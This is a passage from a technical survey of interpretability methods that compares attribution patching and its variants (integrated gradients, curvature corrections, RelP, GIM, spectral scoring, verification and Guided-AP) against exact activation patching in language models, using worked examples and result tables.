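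The intermediate points may not matter much for finding circuits. Hanna and colleagues also averaged just two gradients, one from each prompt, and this did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. But the same method can estimate a single effect poorly. For tanh(3a), it gives −1.515, about one and a half times the true effect.

### EAP-GP

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argued that a straight path wastes points where the output hardly changes. For one connection in the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method builds a different path, called GradPath, step by step from the original activation. Each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the contrasting activation. The score is again the total change in activation times the average gradient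 along the path.

They tested it in GPT-2 small, keeping 2.5% of the connections.

| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI run time | Greater-Than faithfulness | Greater-Than run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP, five steps | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The circuits improved, but the argument for the method does not show that its scores are closer to exact effects. Flat stretches belong in the average because the output changes little there. In the tanh example, leaving out the flat half and averaging the gradient only between 0.5 and 0 gives an estimate of −1.81, almost twice the true effect. The path also may not end at the contrasting activation, because each step has a fixed length of 1. An approximation of an integral becomes more accurate with more points, but using more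 than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. The researchers attribute this to unstable gradients near the end of the path.

EAP and EAP-IG were still standard baselines in November 2026, when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues criticised them in *Beyond Patching* (2026) for depending on the choice of contrasting prompt. Their alternative needs only paraphrases of the same prompt, and it matched or beat this family of methods on twelve tasks in two small models. But it ranks units by patterns in the gradients of the model's weights, so a unit's score does not predict the effect of any particular replacement.

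### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang took the other route and estimated the error of attribution patching from second derivatives. They split the error into two parts:

exact effect − estimate = ½δᵀHδ + remainder.

For a neuron, the first part is ½M″δ². For an attention head, H is the Hessian, a table with a second derivative for every pair of entries in the head's activation. δᵀHδ combines these derivatives into a single number for the curvature in the direction of the patch.

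A computer can find this number without building the table:

1. Run the model forward, then backward to get the gradient.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ, which gives one number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number. The result is Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product.
4. Multiply by δ again, halve the result, and add it to the original estimate.

On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

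The remaining error is at most L|δ|³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the path. For small changes this is a clear improvement, because halving δ cuts the bound to an eighth. But an ablation may be too large a change for the curvature at the starting point to be informative. In the tanh example, the correction adds −0.088 to the original −0.030, and the new estimate of −0.118 is still less than an eighth of the true effect. For the change from 0 to 1, the correction is zero because the curve is steepest at 0 and so has no curvature there, which leaves the estimate three times too large.

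Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps and applies the correction at each one. This lowers the bound to L|δ|³/(6K²), so doubling K cuts the bound to a quarter.

| Method for tanh(3a), from 1 to 0 | Backward passes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1 | −0.030 |
| One gradient with a curvature correction | 2 | −0.118 |
| Five steps, each with a curvature correction | 10 | −0.977 |
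| Five gradients at midpoints | 5 | −0.995 |
| Exact replacement | 0 | −0.995 |

Here, plain gradients at the midpoints are more accurate than the multi-step correction and need half as many backward passes. This holds more generally for smooth functions. The error of both methods falls with the square of the number of steps, but the standard error bound for the midpoint rule is a quarter as large. Second derivatives therefore have no theoretical advantage over gradients at well-chosen points.

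### Which part of the network causes the curvature?

Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error comes from later layers, based on a test of neurons read before the activation function f. They compared the curvature of the whole network, M″, with that of the activation function, f″. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of only 0.04. Using ½f″δ² as the correction produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

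However, this test does not separate the two sources of curvature. If z is the neuron's total input and N describes the rest of the network, then M = N(f(z)), and the chain rule gives

M″ = N″ × (f′)² + N′ × f″.

The neuron's own curvature, f″, contributes to the metric's curvature only when multiplied by N′, the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. Two neurons with the same f″ can therefore contribute very different amounts of curvature, or even curvature of opposite sign. A correction that leaves out N′ should fail even if the activation function causes nearly all of the error.

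The activation function probably causes most of the error for these neurons, since the error is far smaller when researchers read the neurons' values after that function, which removes the f″ term. The conclusion about later layers is safer for attention heads and for neurons read after the activation function, because the replaced value does not then pass through the unit's own activation function.

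### The reliability score

The size of the correction can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as

|½δᵀHδ| ÷ |first-order estimate|.

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate by as much as its own size. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching had missed head 11 in layer 4, which scored 1.32. The correction moved the head up to 12th place and raised its estimated effect to 0.404, still about half the true value.

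In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all estimates, and about a third of those were off by that much. These figures imply that about 2% of all estimates were off by more than half but were not flagged.

An estimate can be inaccurate even when its score is low, because the score depends on curvature at the starting point. For tanh(3a) going from 1 to 0, the score is 3.0, which correctly indicates a problem. Going from 0 to 1, the score is 0, even though the estimate is three times too large. The mathematics also applies only to smooth functions. A network with sharp corners can have no curvature at the starting point and still change abruptly farther along.

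Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged units, and report that on IOI in GPT-2 small this gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the compute. But the score used to flag units already requires the Hessian-vector product, and the one-step correction then takes only an addition. Flagging can save compute only when the next step needs more compute than that, as a multi-step correction or an exact patch does.

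### How much the correction helps

For a typical attention head, the one-step correction worked well. The median error fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the replacement value was zero, the median error fell from 13.2% to 2.2% for GPT-2 small on IOI and from 19.2% to 4.1% for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion.

Results for the most important heads were more uneven, as the top-5 errors show.

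| Model and task | One gradient | One correction | Five corrected steps | Ten-point integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

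In Pythia-410M, a single curvature correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patch changed the activations so much that an estimate based on the curvature at the starting point overshot the true effect. Taking several smaller steps reduced the error to only slightly below its uncorrected level.

The large errors that remain are puzzling because integration over one head at a time should converge to the exact effect as points are added. With ten points, the top-5 error for Gemma-2-2B was still 40.57%. In Pythia-410M, the error was 18.47% with 35 points, no better than with ten, so the cause may be something other than too few points, such as a difference in numerical precision or a mismatch between the intervention that the researchers estimated and the one they measured. Until someone finds the cause, these results do not show how accurate either method could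 be on factual completion.

For neurons, reading the activation after the activation function gives a better estimate than correcting a reading taken before it, and takes no extra passes. In Pythia-410M, the correction cut the median error of readings before the function from 35.2% to 11.7%. The error of readings after the function was only 4.3% without the correction and 4.0% with it. In Pythia-2.8B, the correction lowered the error of readings after the function from 6.2% to 6.1%.

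### Correcting many units with one product

The correction for one unit takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching that unit exactly takes one forward pass and leaves no error. So the correction can save compute only if a single calculation serves many units. Zhang and Wang describe how to do this by computing one Hessian-vector product for all units together and reading each unit's correction from its own part of the result.

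However, each part also contains curvature terms that link the unit to all the others. M = ab has no curvature when a moves alone, so a single gradient already predicts the correct drop of 1. If both units move from 1 to 0, the joint product is −1 for each. The correction for a is then ½ × (−1) × (−1) = +½, which reduces the predicted drop from the correct value of 1 to ½, the same score that the shared path gives.

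The small median errors for attention heads suggest that these cross-terms are usually minor, unless the researchers calculated those corrections separately. They did so in a test of circuits, where they scored each connection in isolation. Five corrected steps beat both EAP and EAP-IG on two measures of faithfulness in five of six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on IOI, EAP-IG did better on one measure and EAP on the other. However, scoring each connection in isolation removes the reduction in compute that makes gradient methods attractive.

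The correction may be unnecessary for attention heads, even in an 8-billion-parameter model. If a forward and a backward pass together take as long as three forward passes, patching every head exactly should take about 20 GPU-hours, a thirtieth of the 25 GPU-days needed for integration. Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction in their larger models, and they had to patch the heads exactly anyway to measure the errors. Exact patching is infeasible mainly for neurons, where the correction improved the median estimate least. The correction could still help with the few neurons that have large errors, which a median does not reveal.

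## Do altered backward passes do better at the same cost?

Integration and curvature corrections improve on a single gradient by adding passes. Other methods keep the two forward passes and one backward pass of attribution patching, but replace the true gradient with a different number at certain steps of the backward pass. Their scores can be much closer to the effects of ablation, but without the true gradient, they may be wrong even for small changes.

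### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older method for explaining a network's predictions. It treats the output metric as credit, called relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. It splits each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit's value of 10 came from contributions of 6 and 4, a relevance of 5 splits into 3 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores satisfy completeness within each layer. DeepLIFT is a similar method.

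A unit's relevance equals its activation times a propagation coefficient, which plays the role of the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put this coefficient into the formula for attribution patching:

score = (contrasting activation − original activation) × propagation coefficient.

In a linear network, the coefficient is the gradient and the two methods agree. Transformers have four kinds of nonlinear step at which ordinary gradients don't conserve the total. For each kind, RelP has a rule that treats part of the step as a constant during the backward pass.

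| Step | What the rule holds constant | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The scale that the layer divides by | Credits that cancel to zero |
| Activation function | The factor that multiplies the input | Too little credit where the curve is flat |
| Attention | The attention weights | Credit through the weights on top of credit through the values |
| Multiplicative gate | Half of the product | Double counting |

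Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters each layer. Suppose the stream has only two entries, a = 3 and b = 4. Normalisation divides both by the vector's length, 5. M is the first normalised entry, 3/5 = 0.6.

| Entry set to 0 | Exact effect | Gradient estimate | Estimate with constant scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
| b | +0.4 | +0.384 | 0 |

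The two gradient estimates add up to zero because doubling both entries leaves the normalised values unchanged. With a constant scale, the estimates add up to −0.6, as conservation requires, and the estimate for a is exact.

But the estimate for b is now wrong, because a constant scale leaves out part of the exact effect. Ablating b makes normalisation divide a by 3 instead of 5, which raises M. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, identifies this rescaling as one source of self-repair, since normalisation amplifies what remains when an ablation shrinks the residual stream.

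The rule makes little difference when the contribution is small. If a were 0.3 instead of 3, both methods would estimate the effect of ablating it to within 1%. The rule should therefore matter more for a whole layer's output than for a single neuron.

The rule for activation functions works because common ones, such as SiLU, multiply their input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The rule holds this factor constant, which replaces the curve with a straight line from the origin through the current point. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.278 at an input of about −1.28, where its gradient is zero. Changing that input to 0 raises the output by 0.278. The rule predicts this rise exactly, whereas the gradient predicts no change. For replacement values other than zero, the rule is only approximate.

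The half rule applies where a network multiplies two values that may both depend on the same earlier unit. If a unit with activation u = 3 supplies both values, their product is u² = 9, and ablating the unit lowers it by 9. The gradient estimate of this drop is 18 because the unit contributes through both factors, and the rule halves it to 9. If the unit supplies only one factor and the other is a 3 that doesn't depend on it, the gradient estimate is 9, which is correct, and the rule reduces it to 4.5.

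Holding the attention weights constant in the backward pass leaves out any influence a unit has on where later heads attend. In the earlier example of a saturated head, this rule would give the patched key no credit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use this rule in their experiments, and they needed the half rule only for the Qwen and Gemma models, which have multiplicative gates.

### How well RelP agrees with activation patching

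Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP in eight models on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, built from three sentence templates. The contrasting prompt swapped the two names, and the output metric was the logit difference. They patched whole layer outputs and the residual stream, then correlated each method's scores with the exact effects. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

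| Model | MLP output | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
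| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

RelP improves greatly on attribution patching for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was no better than chance, while RelP agreed almost perfectly with the exact effects. For attention outputs, the gain was at most 0.032 in five models, and RelP did slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Only GPT-2 Large showed a clearly larger gain. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP beat attribution patching in every comparison, but its agreement with the exact effects never exceeded 0.63.

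Correlation ignores scale, so scores that were all half the true size would still correlate perfectly with the true values. It also depends heavily on extreme values. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was particularly inaccurate on the first MLP layer, and large errors in a single layer can sharply lower the correlation across all layers.

The test also focuses on cases where attribution patching was already known to be weakest. Zhang and Wang found much larger errors for whole MLP outputs than for neurons read after the activation function. They left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail, so RelP's error for single heads or neurons is unknown.

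### GIM and the problem of redundant attention

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) also holds the normalisation scale constant and halves the gradient through products. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, added a third change, to softmax, because they had found a form of self-repair inside single attention heads. When two tokens carry the same information, lowering one's attention score makes softmax shift weight to the other, so the head's output barely changes.

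They prove that the gradient almost vanishes in this situation. Write s for a token's attention weight and g for the gradient of M with respect to that weight. The gradient for the attention score of token j is then

sⱼ × the sum over other tokens k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

If all the tokens with substantial weight are equally useful, their values of g are equal and the differences are zero, so only tokens with tiny weights contribute to the sum.

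GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass by dividing every score by 2. This flattens the weights, so tokens that carry different information count for more. Suppose a head with output M attends to three tokens with scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Flattening changes the weights from 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003 to 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039.

| Change in M | One score of 5 set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
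|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | −0.003 | −0.330 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.008 | −0.017 |
| Gradient with the flatter weights | −0.095 | −0.189 |

The altered gradient estimates the effect of the joint change much more accurately than the ordinary gradient does, but its estimate for a single change is nearly 30 times too large.

Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. Ablating the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately, and the altered gradient predicted the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient.

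Edin and colleagues then used GIM to find circuits in four models on a public benchmark. One of the benchmark's measures is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which can exceed 1 because a circuit that omits connections favouring the wrong answer can outperform the full model. GIM averaged 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching with one gradient. The methods were almost equal on a second measure, how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, with 0.07 for GIM and EAP-IG and 0.08 for the single gradient. This measure ignores the signs of the scores, and they suggest that GIM's advantage is in distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones.

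The temperature change may not be the main reason for GIM's success. Edin and colleagues removed one modification at a time in a related test that scored words in the prompt instead of connections. On yes-or-no reading questions in Gemma-2-2B, deleting the words that the full GIM ranked highest lowered the output by 59% on average. The drop was 53% without the temperature change, 37% without the constant normalisation scale and 9% without halving.

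### Why GIM did worse for single heads

Zhang and Wang tested GIM on a different question, how well it estimates the exact effect of patching one attention head. It did significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the top-5 error was 55% with GIM and 18% with attribution patching. The exception was Greater-Than in the same model, where the error was 41% with GIM and 44% with attribution patching.

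GIM also chose the wrong heads more often. Zhang and Wang compared the top five and top ten heads with those found by exact patching, for nine combinations of model and task, and GIM did worse in 17 of the 18 comparisons. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five contained 24% of the right heads, compared with 46% for attribution patching. A uniform error in scale would not change the ranking, so it cannot explain this result.

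These results are compatible with the benchmark results because the two tests use different interventions. To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it at once, so redundant units are removed together with their backups. A score that predicts joint effects is therefore useful for choosing which units to keep. When researchers patch a single head, its backups are still intact and compensate for it, so the small exact effect is correct and GIM overestimates it by design. For example, in the network M = min(1, a + b), GIM is meant to credit both units, although ablating either alone changes nothing.

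Edin and colleagues accept this, writing that the choice between individual and joint effects "depends on the causal question being asked". They call it naive to assume, as they do, that all interacting scores change together. They also concede that halving is too coarse for a single component, because it may affect one side of a product more than the other. A word in the prompt usually influences both sides, which may be why halving helped so much in the test on words.

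The disagreement also depends on which heads one looks at. Zhang and Wang found that in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error, which mostly reflects the many heads with small effects, from 4.4% to 2.6%. On factual completion in the same model, it raised the top-5 error, which covers the few heads that matter most, from 69% to 75%. Zhang and Wang say they followed the public implementation of GIM but describe only its change to softmax, so it is unclear how far their results apply to the other two modifications.

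### Tracing circuits through single neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues came closest to scoring every neuron in a large model in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They developed RelP independently at about the same time and applied it to the individual MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They used all four rules, including the one for attention, so a neuron's score excludes its effect on where later heads attend.

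Many earlier circuit studies treated each entry of an MLP layer's output as a neuron, although each entry mixes contributions from thousands of actual neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing, which made circuits about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness.

Their main task was subject–verb agreement, in four sentence patterns. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences whose subjects differed in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and averaged the scores. They counted a neuron at each token as a separate unit. They then took the highest-scoring neurons and tested them on 40 new pairs in the original, unaltered model, with two interventions:

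1. Set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation. If the circuit is sufficient, the logit difference should survive.
2. Set the neurons in the circuit to their averages and leave the rest alone. If the circuit is necessary, the logit difference should disappear.

About 200 neurons came close to passing both tests. RelP also found better neuron circuits than integrated gradients, with one backward pass instead of ten. It still did better when the researchers had no contrasting sentences and scored each neuron against a replacement value of zero. In that version, the scores and the test used different replacement values, so the test could not confirm the size of any individual score.

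A second experiment came closer to testing single neurons. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires identifying Texas before answering Austin. They used RelP to select 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

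Arora and colleagues also varied one neuron in layer 23, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions. This is direct evidence that RelP can find a single neuron with a large effect. But the evidence covers only one neuron, chosen for its high score, and they do not report how closely neurons' scores generally match their exact effects.

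### Scores without a replacement value

The spectral method that Zhang and colleagues describe in *Beyond Patching* scores units from the gradients of the model's weights on paraphrased prompts, without multiplying by a change in activation as RelP and GIM still do. Its units are attention heads and the two large weight matrices of each MLP layer, 168 in all for GPT-2 Small, so it does not score neurons.

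The method has four steps:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts. For each prompt, average the weight gradients over its paraphrases, so that differences in wording partly cancel.
2. Group the gradients into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP matrices of each layer.
3. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared size in each block.
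4. Multiply two numbers for each unit: how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across prompts, and how large a share of the main directions lies in that unit's weights, adjusted for its number of weights.

The rankings are good. To check them, Zhang and colleagues replaced the top-ranked heads' activations with those from a contrasting prompt and measured how fast the behaviour disappeared. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients worked much less well, so the shared directions carry information that size does not.

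But the score does not describe any intervention. One could estimate the effect of deleting a head's weights by multiplying their gradient by the change in those weights. The spectral method skips this step and discards the gradient's sign and overall size. If every gradient in a block became a hundred times smaller, the predicted effect of any small change to those weights would also be a hundred times smaller, but the scores would stay the same. The scores also fail the locality test, because a head's share depends on the other heads in its layer.

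### Does agreement with ablation make up for lost clarity?

The objection to all these methods is that nobody derived their scores from the intervention they are supposed to predict. A gradient is right by definition for a small enough change, but an altered pass has no such guarantee. In the example M = u², lowering u from 3 to 2.9 lowers M by 0.59. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.60, while the half rule predicts 0.30, and it still predicts only about half the true drop when the change is smaller. Researchers therefore have to check whether the scores agree with ablation for each set of models, tasks and units.

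The objection applies to some rules more than others. Holding scales, attention weights and activation factors constant corresponds to a definite experiment, in which a researcher replaces one unit and clamps those quantities at their original values. The result is signed and in the units of the output metric. This experiment differs from ordinary ablation because later units cannot respond as they normally would. Halving a product corresponds to averaging two ablations, one with the other factor intact and one with it already at zero. The raised temperature has no similar interpretation. Edin and colleagues chose it by trying techniques and keeping those that best matched joint ablation.

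Supporters of these methods can reply that measured accuracy matters more than the gradient's guarantee, which is of little use when the change is large. In the IOI tests, attribution patching's correlation for MLP outputs was below 0.6 in six of the eight models, while RelP's was above 0.94 in seven. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found also held up under real interventions in the original model.

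This is a good reply for the cases researchers have tested. It supports using RelP for whole MLP layers on IOI in small models, but RelP's correlation of 0.62 in Qwen2-7B suggests that it may not do as well elsewhere. GIM also shows that success with circuits doesn't establish success with single units. A plain gradient is usually already accurate for neurons read after the activation function, and nobody has yet shown that altered rules predict single ablations of those neurons better. A researcher who wants to use altered rules there should first compare a sample of scores with exact ablations in the same model.

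## Can exact ablations of a few units correct the estimates for the rest?

Patching every neuron in a large model takes too long, but a researcher can usually do a few hundred exact runs. The standard way to use them is verification, which means doing exact patching on units in order of their estimated effects, starting with the largest. Kramár and colleagues based their 2024 tests on this procedure.

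Verifying the top-ranked units with exact ablations removes false positives but misses units that the estimate ranks too low. A researcher who verified only the top 20 heads of GPT-2 small on IOI would never test head 11 in layer 4, the important head that attribution patching missed in Zhang and Wang's tests.

Attribution patching can miss more in mixture-of-experts models, a design that many recent language models use. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks a few small networks, called experts, to process each token. Replacing one expert changes the input to later routers, which may then pick different experts. The output can then jump, and a gradient describes only smooth change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, patched 32 combinations of two or three experts on each of 24 multiple-choice questions. The five combinations with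 the largest attribution patching estimates included, on average, 54% of the true top five in Qwen3.6 and 63% in Gemma 4. Verifying only those five would therefore miss about two of the true top five. Some of the misses were near ties, since the chosen five still had 79% and 85% of the true top five's total effect.

When Xu and colleagues forced later layers to keep their original experts, the error of a five-step curvature correction fell by about 99%, so switching experts caused nearly all of the error. Their predictor simulates these switches and found 79% and 83% of the top five, but it currently takes more computation than running the interventions directly.

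### Bounding what verification has missed

Kramár and colleagues provide a diagnostic for the units that verification never reaches:

1. Set aside the units with the largest estimates, for example the top 1,024.
2. Put each remaining unit into a random subset with a small probability p, such as 1% or 3%. Patch the whole subset at once and record the effect.
3. Repeat this many times. For each unit, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't.
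4. Use a t-test to find the smallest effect size that the data rule out for every remaining unit, at a chosen level of confidence.

With p = 3%, a unit appears in about 30 of 1,000 subsets. Suppose those 30 change the output metric by 0.25 on average and the other 970 change it by 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The unit's estimated effect is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.019, so we can rule out an effect above roughly 0.1 with 99% confidence.

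The bound for the whole set is the largest of the individual bounds. It needs no adjustment for the number of units, because it can be too low only if the bound for the unit with the largest effect is too low. It tends to be higher than necessary, because chance will make the difference large for a few of the many units.

Every run gives information about every unit, which keeps the diagnostic's compute manageable. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues tried it on one prompt pair for which the estimates had missed a unit with a sizeable effect, and the bound reached the size of that effect fairly early. On a set of prompt pairs with no large misses, the bound kept falling as they added runs. Each run used one randomly drawn pair, so the diagnostic took much less compute than verifying 1,024 units on every pair.

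The method assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its units' individual effects. If pairs of units interact, the estimate for a unit is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. In the redundant network M = min(1, a + b), ablating a alone changes nothing, but ablating a lowers M by 1 in the 3% of cases where the subset also contains b, so the estimated drop is 0.03 instead of 0.

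A small p keeps this bias low for one pair of units, but a unit in a large model may interact with thousands of others. Ten thousand interactions of 0.001 each would produce a bias of 0.3, which could hide a real effect of the opposite sign. The t-test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed. When the diagnostic is run over many prompts, it bounds only a unit's average effect, so it can miss a unit that matters greatly on a few prompts.

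### Using the measured errors

Each exact ablation also shows how wrong the estimate was for that unit. If other estimates are wrong in a similar way, the measured errors can help correct them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes the general statistical form of this idea, where researchers have many predictions and a few exact measurements. They use the measurements to work out how far prediction errors bias the overall result, then adjust for that bias.

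Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, applies a similar idea to attribution patching. For one prompt and one layer, with 256 exact measurements, it has five steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot.
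3. Patch the pilot neurons exactly, and subtract each estimate from the exact effect to get its error.
4. Add the median of the 64 errors to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.
5. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.

For example, with nine neurons and four exact measurements, verification alone measures A, B, C and D. Guided-AP draws one pilot neuron from each group of three: B, E and H, whose errors are −0.03, −0.03 and −0.04. It then shifts the unmeasured estimates by the median error, −0.03, and uses the last measurement on A.

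| Neuron | Estimate | Exact effect | Verification alone | Guided-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 (measured) | 0.70 (measured) |
| B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 (measured) | 0.47 (pilot) |
| C | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.42 (measured) | −0.43 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 (measured) | 0.17 |
| E | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.18 (pilot) |
| F | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
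| H | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.07 (pilot) |
| I | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Total error | | | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The total error falls by 43%, but the estimate for neuron I gets worse. It was originally slightly too low, and the shift gives it the wrong sign.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to rare large errors. If the pilot had drawn A instead of B, its errors would have been −0.20, −0.03 and −0.04, with a mean of −0.09 and a median of −0.04. With B verified instead of A, shifting by the mean would leave a total error of 0.36, and shifting by the median would leave 0.11. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting by the median of 64 errors reduced the average error on IOI by 17%, while shifting by their mean reduced it by 5%. On factual completion, the two did almost equally well.

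A pilot of 64 neurons is enough even for a layer with tens of thousands, because the precision of a sample median depends mainly on the size of the sample. Zhang and colleagues prove an inequality which implies that the median of 64 pilot errors lies between the 30th and 70th percentiles of all the errors with at least 98.8% probability. In their tests, pilots of 32 and 64 did slightly better than pilots of 16, and pilots of 128 brought no consistent further gain.

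### How much the shift helps

Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on three layers in each of three models. They compared it with verification alone, measuring as many neurons as the same run time allowed. The table gives the reduction in average error per neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
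| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

For each task in Gemma, Guided-AP had the lower error on at least 96 of 100 prompts. The Qwen results are based on fewer prompts, with only ten for IOI in the 32-billion-parameter model.

A control experiment shows why the pilot has to be representative. Verification already measures the errors of 256 neurons, so the control skipped the pilot and shifted the remaining estimates by the median of those errors. This gave worse results than no shift in eight of nine settings. In Gemma, it raised the error by 93% on IOI and 80% on subject–verb agreement, and lowered it by 3% on factual completion. The verified neurons have large estimates, and their errors differ from those of the thousands of neurons with small estimates.

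The shift works when most errors have the same sign, which is not always the case. In 43% to 51% of the Gemma cases, depending on the task, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign. Part of the shared error may also come from rounding in the unmodified run, which shifts every measured effect by the same amount. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against effects computed with a more precise final calculation, the gain for Gemma on IOI fell from 17.4% to 10.1%. It rose back to 16.3% when they also used the more precise values for the pilot and the verified neurons, so most of the shared error does not come from rounding.

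On factual completion in Gemma, attribution patching's errors were small even before correction, adding up to 1.8% of the total size of the exact effects. This table compares several ways to reduce that error on 30 prompts.

| Method | Remaining error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Verification alone | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| Curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.76% | 18.70 |
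| Eight-point integration for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 146.56 |
| Guided-AP | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 53.43 |

Measuring the neurons with the largest estimates removed only about 6% of the error, because most of the error was spread in small amounts across the rest of the layer. A shift helps in this case because it changes thousands of estimates at once.

Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. On IOI, verification alone took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP to bring the average error on Gemma down to 1%. On subject–verb agreement, 32 exact measurements were enough, and verification took a third as long as Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP stopped at an error of 1.2%, while verification reached 1% after measuring 5,664 neurons. For a target of 2%, plain attribution patching was accurate enough on all three tasks.

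Guided-AP does little to help units that rank too low, because it adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, which leaves their order from most negative to most positive unchanged. A neuron whose estimate is far too small will usually be left out of the final 192 measurements too, and any given neuron in a Gemma layer has only a 0.4% chance of being in the pilot. In these tests, however, both Guided-AP and verification alone found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

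### Learning each unit's error from earlier prompts

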